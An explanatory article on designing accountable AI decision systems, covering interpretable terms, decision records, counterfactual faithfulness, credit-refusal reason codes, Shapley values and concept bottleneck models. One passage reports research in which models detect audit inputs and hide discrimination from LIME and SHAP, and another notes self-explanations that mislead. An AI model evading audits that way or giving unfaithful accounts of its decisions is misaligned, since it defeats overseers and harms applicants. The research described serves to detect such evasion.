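# Designing AI systems to learn human-interpretable terms and keep decision records for later reconstruction

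## The four requirements and the reasoning behind them

An AI system decides a case by turning an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray, into an output, such as a refusal or a diagnosis. Explaining the decision means describing, in words that people use, how the input led to the output. This is hard to do from the system's inner workings. At the core of the system is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions or far more. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the numbers a little to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule such as "refuse if income is too low", and in a large model nobody can simply read one off the finished numbers. While the model runs, it computes intermediate values, called activations, which normally disappear once it has produced the output. A system can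 record events as they happen in a file called a log, but whether anyone can later use the log to work out why an applicant was refused depends on what the designers chose to keep.

In 2017 a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center asked what designers would have to do for an AI system to give the explanations that courts expect. European lawmakers had recently debated a "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection regulation, and AI systems were widely thought to be black boxes. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) examined what explanations American law already demands of human decision-makers and whether AI systems could supply them. They concluded that AI systems mostly could, if their designers prepared for it, and that for now the law should hold these systems to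 about the same standard as people.

The law applies that standard unevenly. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. The group found that society generally asks for an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decider, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect one. When the law does require an explanation, it requires much the same content each time, which makes an engineering specification possible.

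### What an explanation has to answer

An explanation describes how far a particular input determined or influenced the outcome. Doshi-Velez and colleagues turn this into three questions and say that an explanation should answer at least one of them.

One question is what the main factors in the decision were. A court may want to confirm that a child's interests counted in a custody ruling, or that race did not count in a prosecution. A second question is whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. This matters most when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, because knowing that it played some part tells us little about whether it was used properly. A third question is why two similar-looking cases came out differently, or two different-looking cases came out the same. A bank may properly rely on income, but if it relies on income heavily for one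 applicant and hardly at all for the next, its decision-making is flawed.

These requirements can be met without tracing bits through the machine, just as a witness can testify without describing the signals in their neurons. To learn whether race affected a loan refusal, an investigator can resubmit the application with only the race changed and compare the decisions, without learning the lender's trade secrets. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) bases a form of explanation on this idea. In its example, an applicant learns that the lender refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. Such an explanation gives the score the system returned for the actual values of the variables, and the score it would have returned if certain values had been different and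 everything else had stayed the same. Ideally it describes the smallest change that would alter the result, though Wachter and colleagues add that describing several different changes may help an applicant more, since some circumstances are easier to change than others.

### From the questions to the requirements

An investigator can therefore work without looking inside the system, but still needs words for the factors, the original case, and a system that can run that case again. Doshi-Velez and colleagues state what follows from this in two sentences near the end of their technical argument. Those sentences contain four requirements.

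One requirement is to list the terms, which are properties that people name and reason with, such as "insufficient income" or "hypertension". A loan form already has a box for income, but a self-driving car's camera delivers pixels, and a list of influential pixels wouldn't help answer any question a court would ask. Somebody has to choose the vocabulary, and a poor choice can make an explanation impossible to express. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". If the only available vocabulary is which patches of the image are present, no combination of patches can express that the whole picture is brownish.

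One requirement is to supply annotated examples, because putting "sepsis" on a list does not enable a model to detect it in ten thousand variables of patient data. The usual method is to train the model on many inputs that people have labelled with the terms that apply. Some designs, such as concept bottleneck models, also compute the outcome from the listed terms alone. Researchers have also searched for terms in a model after training, as with the chess program AlphaZero.

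One requirement is that the system store data from each decision. To find out whether a different income would have changed a loan refusal last March, an investigator needs the original application. The group mentions inputs, intermediate steps and outputs. The record should also include the model's version and settings, because a lender that has retrained its model since March could otherwise examine the wrong one. Reconstruction means using this record to work out what the system did, and in what order. The EU's AI Act has since made some logging mandatory.

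*Make later probing possible.* Probing a decision means rerunning the recorded case with an input or a term changed. If the company has deleted the model, a perfect record still allows reconstruction but not probing, so the second and third questions go unanswered. Probing can also be hard when everything is intact. Changing the income on a form is easy, but checking whether a face-recognition gate discriminates by gender requires a second face that differs only in gender, and it is not obvious what that face looks like.

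The requirements depend on one another. An engineer who has records of a system's decisions can reproduce a refusal exactly, but needs human-interpretable terms to explain it to the applicant. Without the records, the engineer can use those terms only to explain how the system behaves today, which may not be how it behaved when it refused the application.

A model can use a sensitive term it was never given, because shopping or healthcare data can stand in for age, gender or class without anyone intending it. People often assume that a decider who never saw an applicant's race could not have used it, but this doesn't hold for models. To check for such stand-ins, designers must measure the property they want the system to ignore. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept this and ask for rules that limit the use of this data to checking.

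### Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can be clear but false, so the group treats it as a second, simpler system and compares its outputs with those of the original system.

Write f for the AI system and x for the case at hand, so that f(x) is the decision. Write e for the rule that the explanation of this case amounts to. The explanation is *local*: e only has to account for x and its neighbourhood, and another applicant may get another rule. One person's refusal may come from payment history and another's from low income. *Counterfactual faithfulness* requires two things:

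- e(x) = f(x), so the rule gives the decision that the system gave;
- e(x′) = f(x′) for every x′ that differs slightly from x.

Nobody can try every x′, so in practice one tries a sample and reports the share on which the two agree.

Suppose a lender's system computes a score, in thousands of dollars, equal to income minus twice the applicant's debt minus 3 for each missed payment. It approves applicants who score 32 or above. An applicant with an income of 50, debts of 10 and one missed payment scores 50 − 20 − 3 = 27 and is refused. The lender explains that the income was too low and that 55 would have been enough. This explanation amounts to a rule: approve if income is at least 55, otherwise refuse. The rule and the system agree on the original application. Here are ten altered versions of that application.

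| Change to the application | Score | System | Explanation's rule | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 48 | 25 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Income 52 | 29 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Income 54 | 31 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Income 56 | 33 | approve | approve | yes |
| Income 58 | 35 | approve | approve | yes |
| Debt 9 | 29 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Debt 7 | 33 | approve | refuse | no |
| No missed payment | 30 | refuse | refuse | yes |
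| Debt 9, no missed payment | 32 | approve | refuse | no |
| Income 56, debt 11 | 31 | refuse | approve | no |

The explanation based on income matches 7 of the 10 decisions. Everything the lender told the applicant about income was true, but an applicant who earned a little more and borrowed a little more would have been refused again and had good reason to feel cheated. A longer explanation, "Approve if income minus twice the debt is at least 35", matches 9 of the 10, and only a rule with all three factors matches all 10.

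Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME around that trade-off between faithfulness and brevity. LIME switches parts of an input off at random (words in a text, patches in an image), records the model's output each time, gives more weight to variants close to the original, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Formally, it picks the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the model f near the input x, π sets what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts, but LIME traced its outputs to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on either subject.

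A regulator could use the agreement share to set a rule, such as requiring faithful explanations in a set proportion of cases or in certain contexts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues liked this flexibility because it allows complicated logic in the few cases that need it. But the share depends on which inputs the auditor varies, and the word "slightly" doesn't specify them. If the lender's auditor had varied only income, the test would have included only the first five rows, and the explanation would have scored 100%.

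Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this problem goes beyond sampling. One established measure deletes the features that an explanation names and checks whether the model's score drops. Another keeps only those features and checks whether the score holds. The two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They attribute the conflict to the word "faithful", which leaves open what exactly the explanation claims and over which alternatives, rather than to a fault in either measure. On their account, whoever runs the test has to justify those choices from the setting. That seems right, and it means the 2017 definition is incomplete until someone specifies the altered inputs.

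### People and machines as explainers

A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis at the time can usually give some later, if the patient sues, but an AI system can do this only if it was designed to. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the paper, Kortz says that people naturally describe their inner processes as cause and effect, if not always accurately, whereas designers have to build that ability into an AI system deliberately. Society can therefore wait until somebody wants an explanation from a person before weighing the burden of providing it. For an AI system, the choice has to be made at the design stage, because a system that discards its data cannot reconstruct its decisions later. In the group's comparison, the machine's weakness is that it "requires up-front engineering, explicit taxonomies and storage", and its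 strengths are that it can store and reproduce its steps exactly and is not subject to social pressure.

Newer evidence changes both halves of this comparison. The low opinion of human explanations rests on work like a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson, recounted in *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings, strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and gave reasons that never mentioned position. More recent studies give more favourable results. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films and then state how much each attribute had counted. The stated weights correlated with the weights that best fitted the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average for homes, and 0.57 for films (1 would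 be a perfect match). In well-known experiments on choice blindness, the experimenter secretly swaps what people chose, and they defend a choice they never made. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that participants had often noticed the swap and kept quiet.

The 2017 group wrote that AI systems, unlike people, cannot refine an explanation afterwards without more training data. Today's language models will explain any answer on request, and their explanations are informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then asked other models to predict each model's answer for a real record that differed in at most two features. Seeing the explanation closed 11–37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without it and perfect accuracy. But 5–15%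 of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not intervening to justify letting a car run straight into four men, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped. The choice of altered inputs matters here too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that the benefit depended strongly on how they reworded the questions, and that it was about twice as large for a weak AI judge as for a strong one.

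This probably doesn't make the four requirements obsolete, partly because examples still help. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two models to choose according to random hidden weights, then asked them to report the weights. The reports correlated with the actual weights at about 0.5, and at about 0.75 after further training on examples of accurate reports. It is also unclear whether models produce such reports by inspecting their own workings. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show they do. In one, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. In the other, models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from a leading prompt. More fundamentally for accountability, a model composes a new explanation when someone asks, and checking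 that explanation still requires the recorded case, the same version of the model and a way to probe it.

### Where the approach runs out

Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that listing terms works best when a statute or regulator names them beforehand. In a lawsuit the relevant terms often emerge only afterwards, and if nobody measured age, nobody can find out which data served as a proxy for it. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday over its hiring software, covered in WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Testing such a claim by probing requires applicants' data on all three, and not every employer records disability. The group offers partial remedies. A court can draw inferences against the party that should have kept the information, or impose liability for unreasonable record-keeping.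 Engineers can sometimes train a substitute for the missing term quickly, and the parties can agree on which substitute is acceptable.

Requiring explanations is also costly, especially for small companies. A toaster that had to explain its decisions might never reach the market. More seriously, a firm that must explain everything may reject a more accurate system because its logic does not reduce to a few nameable factors. The group thought the requirement was still justified for loan approvals, where explanations let society verify that lenders do not discriminate, but conceded that it had little data on the costs.

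Statistics answer some questions about an AI system better than records of individual decisions do. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Such figures help in deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, and using them doesn't require explaining any single manoeuvre. Some discrimination also shows up only in aggregate data. But crash rates can't establish who was to blame for a particular crash.

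Proof is even stronger where it is available. People trust encryption because of mathematical guarantees, and a lottery is fair because it follows a fixed procedure, even though nobody can explain why a given number came up. Such guarantees require a fully specified problem, and the group judged that most problems can't be fully specified.

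## Loan refusals in the United States: reasons listed in advance

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give people reasons for refusing them credit. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now writes those rules, which include a sample list of reasons. Lenders have matched the output of scoring formulas to such lists for decades, making this the oldest large-scale use of terms listed in advance.

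### What a refusal letter must contain

A lender has 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must either state its reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or that their credit score was too low.

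The main sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons and a box for "other". Among them are "length of employment", "no credit file" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender may not just tick the closest reason. If it considers only references from banks, for example, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A lender whose model relies on something not on the list therefore has to add a term for it.

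The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must match the factors the system actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. If a loan was refused because of the age of the applicant's car, the letter must include that reason, even if its connection to repayment is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so the letter can list "length of residence" without adding "too short". The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Of the three questions that the Harvard group wanted explanations to answer, a refusal letter answers the one about main factors. It does not tell the applicant whether a change in any of them would have reversed the decision.

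### Federal guidance in late 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders are not excused from giving reasons because their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) warned lenders that use AI against using the sample checklist when it does not reflect their real reasons. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

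Both circulars interpreted rules that remain in force, so the withdrawal removed only an official statement that applied those rules to AI by name. The CFPB's July 2026 amendments to Regulation B concern discrimination and do not change the duty to give reasons. The warning about ticking the closest reason was in Appendix C before the circular repeated it, and the rules make no exception for models that are hard to explain.

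In April 2026, bank supervisors replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models, but the new version excludes generative and agentic AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. Under the framework, a bank's legal duties stay the same when it uses AI, though AI may make outcomes harder to explain, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that the framework is not binding, but that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

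Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The text of Regulation B already comes close to guaranteeing this, but it is weak on accuracy because it requires lenders to describe their real reasons without prescribing a test of whether they have.

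### How a scorecard produces reasons

A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from the average for a reference group, ranks the differences and reports the largest. The CFPB commentary accepts two reference groups, either all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In practice, each factor has a short code that stands for a phrase in the letter, so people in the industry call the results reason codes.

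Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 160.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 40 | 55 | 15 | 58 | 18 |
| Payment history | 45 | 50 | 5 | 68 | 23 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 36 | 11 | 37 | 12 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 20 | 28 | 8 | 30 | 10 |
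| Length of employment | 30 | 33 | 3 | 45 | 15 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 238 | 78 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the four main reasons for refusal are debts, length of credit history, recent inquiries and payment history, in that order. If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants instead, payment history moves from fourth to first, length of employment is third, and the letter no longer lists recent inquiries. Both methods are acceptable, and the applicant, scorecard and decision are the same under each.

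Both letters are accurate, but they compare the applicant with different groups. The comparison with all applicants explains why this person scored worse than most. The comparison with people near the pass mark is more useful to somebody who wants to be approved next time, though it has limits. If the applicant raised all four factors in the first letter to the near-pass average, they would gain 15 + 11 + 8 + 5 = 39 points, reach 199, and still be refused.

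### Shapley values for machine-learning models

In a scorecard, a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points. In a machine-learning model, it may lower the score slightly for someone with little debt and sharply for someone whose credit cards are at their limit. Factors then have no fixed point values, so the lender needs another way to work out how much each one contributed to the result.

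Many lenders use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method starts with a reference applicant and substitutes the real applicant's values one factor at a time, recording how far each substitution moves the model's output. These movements depend on the order of the substitutions, so the method averages over every possible order.

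A model might predict a 4% risk of default for the reference applicant. The prediction would rise to 8% with the real applicant's high card balances alone, 10% with their missed payment alone, and 24% with both.

- If the balances go in first, they add 4 points and the missed payment then adds 16.
- If the missed payment goes in first, it adds 6 points and the balances then add 14.

The average is (4 + 14) / 2 = 9 points for the balances and (16 + 6) / 2 = 11 points for the missed payment. These add up to the full 20-point difference between the two applicants, and the letter lists the missed payment first.

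For a model with *n* factors, the general formula for factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, and |S| is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S are added before *i*. Twenty factors allow about 2.4 quintillion orders, so software such as SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses shortcuts or works from a sample.

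For an ordinary scorecard, the formula gives exactly the points lost in the table, so it generalises the older method. Like that method, it has the weakness that its results depend on the choice of reference applicant. If the reference applicant had card balances as high as the refused applicant's, the balances would contribute nothing, the missed payment would account for all 16 remaining points, and the letter would not mention card balances.

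The lender must also translate the model's variables into terms. A model may contain five measures of card use. If each contributes 3 points and a missed payment contributes 8, the missed payment ranks first, even though card use contributes 15 points in total. Shapley values can be added, so the lender can avoid this by summing them for each term before ranking. The lender decides whether to do this, and the decision can change the main reason given in the letter.

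### Are the reasons accurate?

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test tools that explain credit models' decisions, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They tested tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on models ranging from simple to complex. Each tool had to identify the few features that contributed most to an applicant's refusal. The researchers then changed those features and measured how far the predicted risk moved, compared with changing features chosen at random. Some tools reliably found features that affected the model's predictions, but none was best at everything, and the results depended heavily on how the lender set the tool up.

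That is encouraging, and the method is close to a test of counterfactual faithfulness. But random features are a weak baseline, because a tool can easily outperform them and still rank the second most important reason first or miss the fourth.

Explanation methods also conflict with each other. Satyapriya Krishna, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared several popular ones in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using a German credit dataset among others. The methods often gave different top features for the same prediction, or ranked the same features differently. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work and had no principled way to settle them. A lender could therefore try several methods and send the applicant whichever reasons suit the lender best.

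A lender could also build a model that hides its real reasons from these methods, which test models on artificial applicants made by mixing one person's values with another's. Such mixtures often look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that detected the artificial cases and decided them on a harmless feature, but decided real cases purely on a protected attribute, such as sex in the German credit data. LIME then named the harmless feature as the main reason almost every time. SHAP was harder to fool, but was often fooled too. An examiner should therefore test the model on recorded applications and not rely on the lender's attribution software. A recorded application with only the sex changed looks much more like a real one than these mixtures do, so the model would have more trouble detecting the test.

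### Records, and explanations made from them

An examiner can run that test only if the lender still has the application. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, lenders must keep applications, the information they used to evaluate them, and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The period is 12 months for most business credit and can be as short as 60 days for larger businesses. A lender that decides by computer may keep just the data it entered into the system. Any lender that learns it is under investigation or has been sued must keep the records until the matter ends.

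This leaves two gaps for reconstructing a decision. First, the section does not mention the scoring model or its version, although it does require lenders to keep the criteria they use to select people for unsolicited credit offers. Second, Congress extended the deadline for suing under the Act from two years to five (Federal Register, 2011), but the retention period is still 25 months. An applicant who sues in the fourth year may therefore meet the deadline but find that the lender has lawfully destroyed the evidence.

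Trung Dong Huynh, Luc Moreau and colleagues worked with the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, to build a demonstration loan system that keeps fuller records. As it runs, the system records the provenance of its data, meaning where each piece came from and what happened to it. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (2021) describes how they generated explanations from that record to meet European data-protection duties.

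The record is a graph in a standard format called PROV, with three kinds of node. Entities are things such as an application, a credit report or a trained model. Activities are steps such as training the model or scoring an applicant, and agents are the people, organisations and software responsible for them. Links show which activity used or produced which entity. For a refused loan, a program can trace the decision back through these links to the scoring step, then to the credit report and the model, and from the model to its training data and the people who approved it.

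To produce an explanation, the program searches the graph for a particular pattern and puts what it finds into a prepared sentence. It might use one pattern to find the sources of the data behind a decision and another to check whether a person reviewed it. Huynh and colleagues sorted the explanations by audience and legal purpose, because an applicant who wants to contest a refusal and an official auditing the lender need different information from the same record.

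Provenance records cover much that reason codes miss. A letter that gives "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason may describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the applicant, if the credit report belonged to somebody else. A provenance record identifies the report that was used. But a graph showing that a model used an applicant's income does not show how much the income mattered, so a lender would still need Shapley values or a similar method and would have to store the results with the graph. Provenance would probably also be harder to record at a bank than in a demonstration, because a bank's data passes through old systems and outside suppliers that may record very little.

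### Measuring what lenders may not ask

Accurate reasons can still hide discrimination. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A refusal letter that cites length of employment may describe the model correctly even if the model penalises women who took time off to raise children. Lenders need data on applicants' sex or race to check for such a proxy, but Regulation B forbids them to ask for it for most kinds of credit.

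The exceptions include many home loans, for which lenders must collect this information so that regulators can check for discrimination. For other loans, a lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, if the applicant is free not to answer. In 2010 Congress also ordered lenders to collect data on small-business applicants, but the CFPB does not require compliance until 1 January 2028. For car loans, credit cards and most personal loans, a lender or regulator looking for racial disparities usually has to estimate applicants' race.

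The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines an applicant's surname with their address. Census data show how people with a given surname describe their race, and what share of each racial group lives in a given neighbourhood. The method multiplies the two:

P(race | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(neighbourhood | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, ignoring other groups. One of them lives in a neighbourhood with six times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The weights are 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that this person is Black is 2.4 / 3.0 = 80%. Another lives in a neighbourhood with four times as large a share of the country's white population as of its Black population. The weights are then 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for Black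 and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for white, so the estimated probability that this person is Black is 0.4 / 2.8, or about 14%.

The CFPB and the Justice Department relied on such estimates in 2013, when the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million over higher interest charges to minority borrowers. Critics attacked the method's accuracy. In a 2014 study commissioned by the car-finance industry, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane tested it on mortgage applicants, whose race is on record. When they counted people as Black only if the estimated probability was at least 80%, they identified fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants. The industry had a stake in the result, but a strict cut-off is bound to miss people whose names and addresses are not typical of their group.

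Such misses are not random, and they can distort the result even when every probability is correct. Imagine 100 applicants like the first person above, of whom 80 are Black, and 700 like the second, of whom 100 are Black. The lender approves 50% of the first group and 80% of the second, regardless of race within each. It therefore approves 120 of the 180 Black applicants (67%) and 490 of the 620 white applicants (79%), a true gap of 12 percentage points. With a cut-off of 80%, the analyst counts the whole first group as Black and the whole second group as white, and reports a gap of 30 points.

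In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues found this kind of overestimate in real mortgage data. Analysts can instead count each applicant fractionally, for instance as 80% Black and 20% white, which gives the correct 12 points in the example. But if the lender had treated Black and white neighbours with the same surname differently, fractional counting would have made the gap look too small. An estimate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the lender treated applicants of different races, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

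Lenders now have less reason to check their models for proxies for protected traits. Until July 2026, Regulation B allowed claims of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it hurt a protected group without a legitimate business justification. The CFPB has stopped using that approach under the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, but a model that uses a proxy by accident is a typical case of disparate impact. Civil-rights and community groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October to restore the protections, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Another challenge is pending in Washington, according to the NCLC, a consumer-law centre.

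## Knee X-rays and birds: training a model on listed terms

An X-ray consists of pixels, without the named fields of a loan application. A model can grade arthritis accurately from those pixels without containing anything a doctor would recognise as "bone spur". A radiologist who disagrees with the grade then cannot find out what the disagreement is about.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models that first predict a list of terms from the image and then compute the answer from those terms alone. Researchers had tried this on faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary models soon became more accurate, and many people concluded that a model had to give up accuracy to work in human terms. Koh and colleagues checked whether this was still true. They also studied what happens when somebody corrects one of the terms, which earlier work had not done.

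### A forerunner in eye scans

A team from DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London had already built a similar medical system. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes two models that run in sequence. The first takes a three-dimensional scan of the retina and assigns each part to one of 15 classes, which cover anatomy, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The second receives only the resulting tissue map and recommends how urgently to refer the patient.

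The team marked tissue types by hand on only about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans. The first model learned from these slices and then produced tissue maps for 14,884 further scans, from which the second model learned to make referrals. The system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the best two of eight human experts working from the scan alone.

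De Fauw and colleagues also trained a model to go straight from scan to referral, and its error rate was 5.5% as well, so using the tissue map did not reduce accuracy. The map also means that when the hospital uses another maker's scanner, engineers have to retrain only the first model, because the second does not use the raw scan. A doctor can inspect the map, but because it is a picture, the doctor would have to redraw part of it to find out what the system would recommend if there were less fluid under the retina.

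### From pixels to terms, and from terms to an answer

Koh and colleagues reduced the middle step to a short list of numbers. Write x for the image, y for the correct answer, and c for the values that people have assigned to the k terms on the list. The model has two parts:

- g turns the image into k predicted term values, ĉ = g(x);
- f turns those values into the predicted answer, ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

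Those k numbers form a "bottleneck" because f receives all its information about the image through them. An ordinary image model computes its answer in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Designers can easily convert one by shrinking a layer to k numbers and adding a penalty during training whenever a number differs from the matching annotation. They need the annotations only for training, since the finished model predicts the terms itself.

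There are three ways to train the two parts. Let L_Y measure the error in the answer and L_C the error in a term.

- *Independent* training teaches f to predict the answer from people's term values, by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y). It teaches g separately to predict those values from the image, by minimising Σ L_C(g(x), c). The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- *Sequential* training teaches g in the same way, and then teaches f from g's predictions, by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y). If g often misjudges a term, f can learn to give that term less weight.
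- *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once, by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)], where j runs over the terms.

The weight λ sets how much the terms matter compared with the answer. Suppose a small adjustment would reduce the error in the answer by 0.05 and increase the total error in the terms by 0.10. If λ is 1, the sum goes up by 0.05 and training avoids the adjustment. If λ is 0.01, the sum goes down by 0.049 and training makes it. As λ gets close to zero, the trained model approaches an ordinary one whose middle layer has no particular meaning. As λ becomes very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

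### How accurate the models were

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have arthritis of the knee or are at risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients. They trained the model to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity. They merged the two mildest grades, so the scale ran from 0 to 3. The ten terms were radiologists' ratings of bone spurs, bone hardening (sclerosis) and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee.

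The researchers started with 18 terms and dropped eight, including cysts, because each appeared in at most 5% of the training X-rays. The model could not learn them from so few examples, and keeping them on the list made its grades worse. As a result, the model's explanations never mention cysts, even when a patient's X-ray shows one.

The second dataset had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Paid members of the public had labelled the attributes and often disagreed, for instance over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled these disagreements by majority vote within each species, so if most crow photographs were labelled as showing black wings, they gave all crow photographs that label.

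| Model | Grade error (X-rays) | Species error (birds) | Term error (X-rays) | Term error (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard, no terms | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that counts large misses more heavily. Grade errors are measured in grades and term errors in standard deviations, so a model that always guessed the average for a term would score about 1 on it. The standard model doesn't predict terms, so its term errors come from linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to estimate a term from a model's activations.

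On X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard model. They also learned faster, and the sequential model matched the standard model with only about a quarter of the data. On birds, the bottleneck models did worse. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for joint training but generous for independent training, which had an error rate of 24.0% against the standard model's 17.5%, or over a third more mistakes.

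Arthritis is a favourable case because doctors define the grade by the features on the list. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports a grade error of only 0.16 when f is given the radiologists' own values for all ten terms. Most of the independent model's error of about 0.44 must therefore come from misreading the X-ray rather than from how it combines the terms.

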